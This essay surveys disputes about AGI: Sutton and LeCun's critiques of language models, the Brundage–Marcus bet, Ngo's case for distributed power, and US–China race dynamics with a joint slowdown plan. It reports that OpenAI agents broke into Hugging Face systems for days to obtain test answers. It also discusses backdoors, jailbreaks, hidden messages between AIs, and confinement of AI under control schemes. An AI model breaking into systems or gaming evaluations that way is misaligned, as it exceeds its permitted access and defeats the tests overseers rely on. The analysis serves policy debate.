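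Patel objected that labs already train language models with reinforcement learning, and that a model trained this way had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought models could start from imitation and then improve through experience. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of a step from known rules, but has to act in the real world to learn what its actions do there. He conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that those who did had always become attached to it and lost to people whose methods scaled better.

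He had already set mathematics aside, so rapid progress there doesn't refute him. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, a set of research-level problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath. By September 2026, according to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. That result counts much more strongly against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read.

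The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence against Sutton. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents how the systems they entered were laid out. The agents tried things, saw what happened and changed course. They also pursued a goal in the ordinary sense, working for days to get the test answers. Sutton could correctly reply that the agents changed only their context and not their weights, but his claim that models don't adjust when something unexpected happens now looks too strong.

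Sutton's position has become more compatible with language models since he co-founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough that covers "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Javed does not object to any amount of training before release, but both men object that learning stops afterward.

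The main obstacle to continuing is *catastrophic forgetting*. If a model updates all its weights after each new example, it damages what it already knew. Sutton and Javed propose two remedies:

- Give every weight its own learning rate, and let the system learn those rates too. Most weights would then barely move, and new lessons would change only the few that matter.
- Keep adding new units with random starting values, so that the network always has fresh material for new ideas. Ordinary training adds randomness only at the beginning.

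Javed thinks a lab could use these methods on a language model trained from scratch, but not on an existing one. If that worked, Sutskever's claim that an ingredient was missing would look more plausible than Sutton's original claim that language models are the wrong place to start.

This gives a clear test, which is whether a model can do one person's job for months, improve at it by changing its own weights, and keep its other skills. Existing products only partly pass. The coding company Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model, but as Javed understands it, each update uses a large batch of data from many users, so nobody can teach a personal copy. Oak Lab hasn't passed the test either. It also hopes to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that ten years of normal hardware improvement gives a factor of about 100, so a lab would have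 to run it on 2,000 watts today. Javed admits that storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with current memory.

### LeCun and world models

LeCun objects that language models learn from text, which he thinks contains too little about how the physical world works. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know roughly what happens when a car leaves the road. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes building systems around a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action. The model predicts an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every pixel of a video, since most details are unpredictable and don't matter. The system then plans by searching for actions predicted to achieve its goals. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, pursues this approach. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he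 still maintained in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

In talks in 2023 he also gave a mathematical argument against them. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000.

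LeCun's formula is right, but his prediction that long answers must go wrong has failed. The prediction depends on errors being independent and the model being unable to recover from them. Agents now run their code, read the error message and try again, so they correct many of their mistakes. If LeCun's assumptions held, error rates would have had to fall enormously for the time horizons METR measures to grow from minutes to many hours.

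LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up much better. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which implies that they can't reliably do so yet. Even a good household robot may not settle the dispute. If a company built one by training a language model on video and robot movements, LeCun could say the company had added a world model, while his opponents could call the result an extended language model.

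### Who gains from being right

Several sceptics have money or careers at stake. Sutton and LeCun run companies built on other methods, and Sutskever's company depends on research that he says the large labs lack. Investors have little reason to fund any of these companies if scaling language models is enough to reach AGI.

People at the large labs have the opposite interest, since their shares are worth more if language models lead to AGI. In October 2025 Karpathy suspected that some of the industry's enthusiasm served to raise money. Javed adds that a new method would probably perform worse at first, and that a company with a successful product can't accept that. But lab staff aren't unanimous. thezvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, so about four in ten don't expect it or aren't sure.

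### The bet between Brundage and Marcus

On 30 December 2024 Brundage made a bet with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

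The two men agreed that success would be strong evidence of *general* intelligence. They left out physical tasks because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and they didn't want the result to depend on hardware. A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible with modest resources per task, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems won't count. The standings below are estimates because the panel hasn't decided yet.

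| Task | Position in late 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Needs a trial on a new release; humour is the hard part | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | A whole novel fits into a frontier model's context | Probably met |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts | Software can check facts against sources, but judges must also like the writing | Open |
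| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong ARC-AGI-3 scores; Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027 | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can look up every case | Close |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents build whole applications, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict conditions | Open |
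| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Models still write poorly | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Same problem | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Major results in mathematics | Disputed |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very large formal proofs exist; the agreed test requires 20 successes out of 20 papers | Close |

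Mathematics has moved fastest. thezvi writes in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026. In late November, he reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says Anthropic then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. If the proof stands, few people would deny that it is of Nobel calibre, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The judges would still have to decide whether it is a scientific discovery and how much Alpoge contributed.

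Writing has moved much more slowly. In the same November issue, thezvi calls AIs "remarkably bad" at it, which fits Karpathy's view that progress is slow where no computer can check the answer. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, Brundage wins only if it does all eight of the other tasks. Even if each had a 90% chance, and the chances were independent, he would win only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a model that was better at one task would be better at most of the others, but it would still be far below the 91% he needs to break even at his odds. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early group of 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

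Brundage probably offered odds that were too generous, but a win for Marcus would be weak evidence that language models are a dead end. One commenter on the bet pointed out that very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage would lose if an AI passed seven of the ten tasks, but that AI could still do much of the world's office work.

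## The case for keeping power over AI distributed

An AI that could do much of the world's office work would make whoever controlled it very powerful, even if it couldn't write a good novel. Ngo thinks the AI safety community has neglected the question of who would control such an AI, and that some of the community's own remedies could concentrate power too much.

Ngo makes the argument in three texts. He published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) in July 2024, while he worked at OpenAI. A short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), followed in October. He gave a longer talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), before the 2024 US election and published it in March 2025.

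### Why safety efforts gather power

Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and model weights secret. He doesn't think this is necessarily selfish or even mistaken, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. They also feel that time is short and that nobody else will act until it's too late, and they work mostly through elites who share their motives.

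Ngo's comparison of AI safety groups with other groups is shaky. One reader asked whether the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society were really less power-seeking, and Ngo admitted that he couldn't be sure. Others pointed out that his own employer was seeking far more power than any safety group, though he had written that people already expect this of companies. Neither objection weakens his main point much, because that point is about how outsiders react.

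Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, and people who want power for its own sake also give good reasons for seeking it. Outsiders therefore often judge a proposal by how it would affect the balance of power, which Ngo considers sensible. His readers argued about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation that had discussed using a powerful AI to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Its defenders said it was designing a plan for others to carry out. Ngo replied that such assurances make little difference to how the rest of the world responds.

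The resistance Ngo lists includes attacks on billionaire funding, complaints about "whose values" AI would have, and a movement for faster progress that rallied around open-source AI. He thinks safety advocates strengthened that movement by attacking open source. A reader replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have clashed with safety advocates anyway. In a comment on *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a lead author of a paper on regulating frontier AI wrote that the paper had acknowledged each of an open-source advocate's main points, but that the advocate had still compared its authors to an "elite panic". If that account is fair, it supports Ngo's claim that power-seeking provokes resistance, but it also suggests that being considerate won't prevent that resistance.

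Ngo expects the struggle to get harder, because people who are extremely good at winning power will join in once they see how much AI matters. He therefore recommends work that outsiders can recognise as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing limits on concentrated power. He also prefers competent decision-makers to ones who already worry about AI. Above all, he wants people to stop thinking that it's their job to "ensure" a good outcome. He argues that this attitude leads them to control others, and that when this backfires, they become more worried and keener on control. He wants them instead to do things that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

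Will Aldred commented that another option was to get better at winning power struggles. Ngo has since moved partway towards this view, writing in 2026 that the community must become much better at handling adversaries. Lukas Gloor argued that people who dismiss AI risk have already shown some lack of competence. Ngo agreed, but said that people who take the risk seriously are good at abstract ideas and usually lack the skill of acting well in confusing, fast-moving situations, which governing in a crisis requires.

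A LessWrong reader was harsher in a later review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, scoring the essay at 0. The reader accepted its facts but thought that American politics would polarise any prominent issue, and that safety advocates therefore have to choose between attracting enough attention to pass laws and avoiding a party fight. This is a good objection to the hope that cooperation will keep AI out of party politics, but it doesn't show that a law nobody trusts would last.

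### Misuse and misalignment

Most discussions of AI risk separate *misuse*, in which a person uses AI to do harm, from *misalignment*, in which the AI does harm on its own. Ngo would drop the distinction. Once AI systems are agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to pursue a harmful goal on its own. From then on, the danger looks much the same as if the AI had chosen the goal.

He also thinks engineers would do much of the same work in both cases:

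| If the AI is the problem | If a person is the problem | What engineers need to do |
|---|---|---|
| It takes harmful actions | A user asks for harmful actions | Monitor what goes on between users and models |
| It behaves well until it sees a reason to stop | Someone has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Find inputs that radically change its behaviour |
| It receives hidden messages from another AI | A user *jailbreaks* it, tricking it out of its safety training | Stop inputs from setting off bad behaviour |

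For governments, he thinks it matters more who has the AI. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army. He proposes the term *misaligned coalition* for a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations could qualify. Investigators often wouldn't need to know whether the people or the machines were in charge.

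This is useful for preventing harm but less useful once harm has happened. The police can arrest a person who misused a model, and the company can close their account. But if the model itself was at fault, every copy may have the same flaw, and closing one account does not fix it.

The definition also leaves out a lot. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get test answers, not power. A terrorist who only wants to kill as many people as possible isn't trying to grab power either. Ngo also doesn't define "illegitimate", and a government and its opponents would often disagree about which of them the word describes.

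### Anarchy or concentrated control

In the 2025 talk, Ngo traces disagreements about AI risk to two trends. Technology lets talented people affect far more of the world than they used to (a Google engineer's change can reach a billion users), and bureaucracy keeps growing. People alarmed by what individuals can do tend to see AI risk as *anarchy*, in which small groups can do enormous damage, and want central control. Those alarmed by bureaucracy tend to fear that a few officials, companies or AI systems will control everyone else, and want decentralisation.

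Ngo associates the fear of anarchy with Democrats and East Coast elites, and the fear of concentrated control with Republicans and Silicon Valley. He leans towards the Republican side but thinks both fears are reasonable, and he worries that AI safety will split along party lines.

His political map was out of date or too simple even then. David Mathers pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the American left has campaigned to break up big technology companies and dislikes the surveillance firm Palantir's ties to the security services. Another commenter, titotal, found distrust of AI companies in almost every left-leaning community they read. Ngo agreed about corporate power, but said that the government insiders he talks to mostly fear anarchy and would find it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

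Ngo had also presented Elon Musk as someone who wanted to decentralise control over information. On LessWrong, habryka offered to bet that within a year Musk would clearly endorse censoring criticism of himself or the Trump administration. Ngo conceded that he should have separated what people advocate from what they want. He thought it would be more accurate to say that they favour decentralisation "until you're in a position where you can centralize power yourself", though he called this probably a bit too cynical. This is a serious problem for his argument, because any group losing a struggle for power has a reason to call for spreading it.

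### The disputed economic evidence

To illustrate the harm bureaucracy does, Ngo shared a graph showing that the US economy grew by about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the EU economy by about 35%. He said the gap was "basically down to regulation". A commenter called AGB replied that the US population had grown by about 20% and the EU population by about 5%. On those figures, output per person grew by about 29% in both.

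Erich Grunewald then cited reports that Europe had fallen behind in *productivity*, or output per hour of work, while more of its people had found jobs. One of these, the Draghi report, attributes 72% of the gap in output per person to productivity. AGB looked again and found that the sources mostly agree that EU productivity is about 82% of the American level today, but their estimates for the 1990s range from 74% to 95%, so Europe may have been catching up or falling behind.

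AGB's best point still holds. Germany, France and their northern neighbours, the countries Americans usually have in mind when they complain about European rules, are about as productive as the United States. Europe's productivity gap with the United States comes mainly from southern and eastern Europe, and regulation may or may not explain it.

Ngo later acknowledged pushback on his graphs and told readers to discount his views somewhat, because he prefers big ideas to detailed analysis. When denkenberger questioned another graph, which seemed to put US government spending at around half of the economy, Ngo said that it probably included state spending but that this wouldn't explain the whole discrepancy.

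These errors weaken his claim that bureaucracy is one of the two main forces shaping the world, but they matter much less to his case about AI. Someone who controlled the AI that a whole country uses for advice, news and work could influence its people far more flexibly than someone who controls Facebook's feed, and this would be true even if European regulation had cost nothing.

### Virtue and institutions

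Ngo thinks AI safety has become influential enough to do large-scale harm. He compares it to environmentalism, which he blames for obstructing nuclear power and so causing climate change. A commenter, jackva, who is also critical of mainstream environmentalism, found this too extreme to take seriously and noted that the movement had greatly reduced air and water pollution. Ngo conceded that "caused" was sloppy but defended his anger.

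Ngo concludes that people with this much influence need virtue, because politics has few clear lines marking when they have gone too far. Raemon rightly objected that "be virtuous" gives no practical guidance, and that it matters a lot which virtues people have. An honest official and a brave one could both follow Ngo's advice and still disagree about whether to publish a dangerous model. Ngo does single out truth-seeking, which would help people admit a mistake but wouldn't settle who should control AI.

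His institutional proposal is more useful. He compares AI governance to the US Constitution, which is designed to prevent both anarchy and tyranny by making each branch of government check the others. He thinks an agency that can approve or veto AI systems isn't enough, because both political camps have to trust the arrangement. He also suggests using AI to govern, for instance to give neutral opinions in political disputes, though he admits he doesn't know what this would look like. Whoever trained such an AI would gain considerable influence over politics without being very visible.

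### Three meanings of distribution

People who want to distribute power over AI may want quite different things:

| Aim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI systems | Anyone can download a powerful model | Nobody can take it back from a dangerous user |
| Spread political control over a few systems | An elected parliament sets the goals of a national AI project | A majority, or the people who run the computers, could abuse it |
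| Limit any one actor's power | Regulators, courts and insurers can each refuse to go along | Decisions may come too late |

A country could achieve one of these aims without the others. If everyone had the same open model but one company owned 90% of the chips, AI systems would be widespread, but that company would still hold most of the power. Millions of voters could share control of a single system through their parliament, which could still use it to persecute a minority.

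Noosphere89 gave a strong reason to care about political control. Rulers have always needed other people to work and fight for them. If AI does both, rulers will have much less reason to keep everyone else alive and well, so institutions will have to serve their citizens more reliably than any have before.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues for limiting authority rather than decentralising it, because a self-governing community can be decentralised and still unfree. It argues that people are safer when no single authority controls a whole area of life. One of its models is irrigation in eastern Spain, where farmers' associations share out the water in each canal and a tribunal in Valencia settles their disputes. Similarly, doctors could govern medical AI by refusing to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and insurers could charge those practices more. A commenter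 objected that professional bodies might call a technology unsafe just because it threatens their members' jobs.

Such checks apply to how people use AI. The Cosmos Institute accepts that these checks can't undo the concentration of frontier development in a few labs, and it leaves the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to governments.

Ngo draws on all three aims without clearly separating them, and he is most convincing when he argues for limits on power. He praises open-source AI as a defence, wants mechanisms that the public would see as legitimate, and cites a constitution that limits every branch of government.

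### An AI that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a lab trains a model that could guide a moderately skilled person through making a virus capable of killing millions. The same model is very good at designing vaccines.

Ngo disagrees with most people that the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons is a reason for central control. He argues that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and that a military will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. Keeping a model secret would therefore do little to stop a military from attacking, but could deprive everyone else of a defence. This is a sound point about militaries, and people who think only of terrorists tend to miss it. But a government that fears retaliation has a reason not to use such a weapon, while some terrorists would welcome the consequences.

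The risk depends heavily on how many people have access to the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people download it, one in a million of them tries to make the virus, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That gives ten attempts and roughly a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If only 10,000 approved scientists could use the model, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, the chance would be about one in 10,000. Sharing the model among thousands of laboratories in many countries would therefore be far safer than publishing it.

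On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sharmake argued that safety advocates might eventually have to stop open-source developers from releasing models like this. Matrice Jacobine agreed about Meta and the French company Mistral but trusted EleutherAI, and probably DeepSeek, not to release them. Such trust offers little protection, because only one developer has to publish the weights, and competitors may be only months behind the leader. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall all the copies.

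So some central control over access looks necessary in this case. But if one security agency controlled access without oversight, it could use the model for a secret weapons programme while denying rival countries the means to make vaccines. To prevent this, the lab could keep the weights while an independent board approves users, inspectors from several countries read the logs, and a court hears appeals. A parliament could set the rules for all of them.

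Every extra check also adds the kind of delay that Ngo complains about. In his talk, he mentions a three-year environmental review, after which the plan was vetoed anyway. A pandemic response would have to move faster than that. One answer is to make it easier to stop access than to grant it. Any inspector could suspend a user at once, but several would have to approve a new user, and vaccine makers could get approval in advance for emergencies. Those rules would still let a hostile inspector cut off a vaccine maker during an outbreak, so the court would need to be able to restore access within hours.

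Ngo's case for spreading things widely is strongest for defence. Hospitals and vaccine makers around the world could use the model through accounts that its operators can close. Better still, governments could pay for air filters, protective masks and early detection of new diseases, none of which would help an attacker much. These measures would protect people against viruses from militaries as well as terrorists, even if central control failed.

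Whether the model could ever be safe to publish depends on how good those defences become. An attacker needs one virus that works, but defenders have to protect nearly everyone against every virus the model could design. They would also need time to install the filters and make the vaccines. Since a release can't be undone, it makes sense to build the defences first and publish later, if at all.

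## The case against calling AGI a US–China race

Foreign inspectors, courts and independent boards all take time, and a government that thinks it is in a race will be tempted to skip them. Many officials in Washington believe the US is in one. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China partly out of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly. Brundage, Adler and Ngo all reject this view, but they dispute different parts of it.

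### The argument for racing

The argument needs five premises:

1. The United States and China are both trying to build AGI first.
2. The first to succeed gains a decisive advantage over the other.
3. It can keep its lead.
4. A country that slows down will lose.
5. Winning is safe for the winner.

Aschenbrenner makes a serious case for the race framing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he compares the military advantage from advanced AI to that of nuclear weapons, and argues that only a healthy lead would let democracies be careful. A country with a two-year lead can spend one year on safety, which a two-week lead doesn't allow. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei has written similarly about "robust military superiority", which he saw as one source of American leverage, alongside shared economic benefits.

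### Whether both countries are racing

Ngo disputes the assumption that a race is under way. He thinks strategists consider the two countries only in broad outline, conclude that they should have reasons to race, and then ask only how to make the race safer. This makes racing seem normal and restraint seem naive, which makes a race more likely. He compares this reasoning to the mathematician John von Neumann's support for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's logic left out most of what kept the two superpowers from nuclear war.

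Ngo expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before anyone builds superintelligence, and thinks this will make both governments cautious. Republicans fear censorship, Democrats fear the power of men like Elon Musk, and China's leaders care a lot about stability. Even at the height of the Cold War, he notes, Americans were fighting over civil rights, and the two rivals raced hardest in space, a fairly isolated field.

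The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is ambiguous. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China wants to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country desperate to reach AGI first would probably buy every chip it could get. But Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and the US government evidently thought this important enough to restrict that month.

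In April 2025, Brundage and Werner judged in *America First Meets Safety First* that Beijing didn't yet see AI as a matter of the Communist Party's survival. They warned that this could change if the United States used AI mainly for military supremacy or to stir up dissent in China. Beijing might then speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or merge its AI efforts into one national champion. It could also build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Their warning fits Ngo's worry about self-fulfilling predictions, though none of these writers has special knowledge of what Chinese leaders intend, and their years at OpenAI help them much more with the other premises.

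### Whether the winner stays ahead

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive military advantage. He writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, without having tested the plan in the real world. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with vastly better AI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government might still strike first if it wrongly believes its missiles are about to become useless, so exaggerating what AGI could do can make war more likely.

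Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) offers commercial evidence against a winner-takes-all contest. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, were Chinese. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. These findings show that no company has secured lasting control of the market, but they are weak evidence about military power, since people often choose a model because it is cheap.

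Brundage objects that nobody can hold a monopoly on the technology. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, published in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released that model, he wrote that a developer needs only scale (computing power and data) and skill (dozens to hundreds of very good researchers and engineers). He had watched competitors match each of OpenAI's advances, usually within months and always within a few years. They typically spent much less, because they could build on what others had published. DeepSeek had at most tens of thousands of high-end chips. The United States therefore has no secret ingredient to guard, and he thought only a war ruinous to both sides could stop China entirely.

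Some commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and Brundage agreed in a narrow sense. Sputnik showed only that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried hard, not that the Soviet Union was ahead overall. The atomic bomb fits his argument even better, because the United States alone had it for four years and then had to live with a Soviet one.

Brundage still supports strict limits on chip exports. This is consistent, because the limits can provide time and relative influence even if they can't secure a monopoly. He and Werner accept that export controls have slowed China's progress, but say the controls have also pushed its researchers to get more out of each chip.

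His evidence comes from the period before AI takes over AI research, and he concedes that an "intelligence explosion" could put the leader far ahead. But he argues that even second place would give China very powerful military and economic tools. He is probably right for most purposes, but this would do little to reassure a country that thinks the leader could disable its defences.

In *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, Adler asks what happens if the United States builds AGI first, and safely. Unlike a race, the competition would not end there. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, the United States would be in danger however good its own system was. To be secure, it would also need what Adler calls *containment*, stopping China from ever reaching certain capabilities, and *verifiable yielding*,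 being confident that China has stopped trying.

China has the same interest in containing the United States. Adler adds that hardly anyone has worked out how to confirm that a country *isn't* building AGI, and that methods for confirming this would also let both sides avoid the race in the first place. One reader saw no reason for China to yield. That objection is strong against a demand that only China stop, but much weaker against an agreement that both countries build powerful AI only together, which came up in the same discussion.

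### Whether slowing down loses and winning is safe

People who say that slowing down means losing often have ordinary safety rules in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the effect of such rules on the race as "so small that even the sign is uncertain". This is a good answer to a politician who opposes audits because of China, but it doesn't cover a pause of several years, which could easily erase a lead measured in months.

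Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, has a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when neither country knows what the other can do, and that prolonging it makes a miscalculation more likely. She would combine fast development with openness about computing power, hardware and energy use. But she admits that openness is risky, because a state that reveals its capabilities while its rival hides them may fall behind. Her argument also depends on the uncertainty ending when AGI arrives, but if AI improves gradually, as Brundage thinks, there may be no single moment of arrival.

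In the same collection, Brundage disputes the idea that winning is safe. He writes that developers can't yet control AI reliably and that competition tempts them to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Some of that change came from safety teams becoming more practised, but he thinks that if this were the whole explanation, they would have caught more of the known faults before release.

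He also fears a *flash war*, in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates beyond control before any leader understands it. A country that won the race to automate its forces would face this risk too.

### The race as a game

A table with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether winning is safe. Suppose each country can race or hold back. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so gets 5 on average. If both hold back, each gets 6 from slower, safer progress. The right-hand column changes one assumption, giving any race a 50% chance of ending with AI out of control and both countries getting 0.

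| Choices | Payoffs if winning is safe (US, China) | Payoffs if half of races end in disaster (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the US races | 10, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 10 | 0, 5 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If winning is safe, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 5, although both would prefer the 6 they would get by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust alone can't solve it, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would gain the most by racing.

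If half of races end in disaster, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5, less than the 6 from holding back too. Each country now does best by copying the other, so the race has become a *coordination problem* with two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race.

With these numbers, racing stops being the better choice once the risk of disaster passes 40%, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth 6. This calculation gives losing to the rival and losing control of AI the same score, 0. If a disaster scored −10 instead, the threshold would be 20%. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who don't is therefore about how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than defeat.

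Brundage's point about monopoly can have the same effect even without a risk of disaster. If the follower soon catches up, coming first might be worth 5, coming second 3, and an even race 4. Both sides then do best by holding back together, as long as each expects the other to do so.

In the right-hand column, a country does better by holding back only if it is more than about 71% sure that its rival will too, which is why Adler's call for verification matters so much. Verification would help even if winning were safe. A country that immediately caught its rival cheating could start racing too. The cheater would then get about 5 rather than 10, which is less than it would get by keeping the agreement.

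Ngo would object that the table treats each country as one person. A president may hold back for fear that AI will help the other party at home, and the table's payoffs don't include that concern.

### A worked plan for slowing down

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for how the United States and China could jointly hold back AI development. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors also want labs to be more open and power to be spread across more companies and countries.

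Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how it would work:

1. The United States and China take joint control of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Big data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
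3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems confined and use them to work out how to align smarter ones.
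6. Around 2040, if experts are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.

The authors think China would agree because it shares many American fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. They don't want to wait much longer than 2040 because agreements break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a delay that might last longer, even decades, and countries would work toward it in stages.

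A country could also cheat by using chips that nobody found. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous intelligence explosion, but it may need less. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have recently, the project could make up for the missing 98.5% in just under four years. It would still have to go well beyond where the country started, and a small secret team would improve its algorithms much more slowly by itself. But the plan also makes AI research transparent, so the team could copy everyone else's improvements.

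Ngo advised the project part-time for a year, and it paid him to write up his remaining criticisms. His first objection is that an "optimistic forecast" hides which parts the authors want. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and AI takes over in 2040. Ngo wants a far slower handover and doubts that ordinary people could understand and consent to this one in time. He had told the authors to remove every date after the deal begins, but they put one in the title.

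Ngo also thinks the plan starts from distrust between the two countries and so neglects politics inside them. He argues that a treaty built on existing national laws would last longer, and that a deal imposed from above could help leaders consolidate power at home. This is his best criticism, because the next president or a hostile Congress could wreck the agreement even if China didn't cheat.

Ngo's third criticism is that the paper too readily assumes a sudden takeoff. AI now does things that would have astonished people ten years ago, yet it has changed the world much less than they would have guessed. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years for control over AI to matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today. Kokotajlo has some sympathy with the other criticisms but rejects this one. He replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster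 than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI is already having a real-world effect by speeding up AI research, which is probably its most important effect. If Kokotajlo is right, there may be no time to put in place the national laws that Ngo wants to start with.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better inspections wouldn't make Plan A acceptable to both governments. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. The plan leaves the hardest bargaining undone. Answering a different critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors said that they had deliberately left many decisions for governments to settle case by case, and would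 welcome a better structure.

### Cheating and inspection

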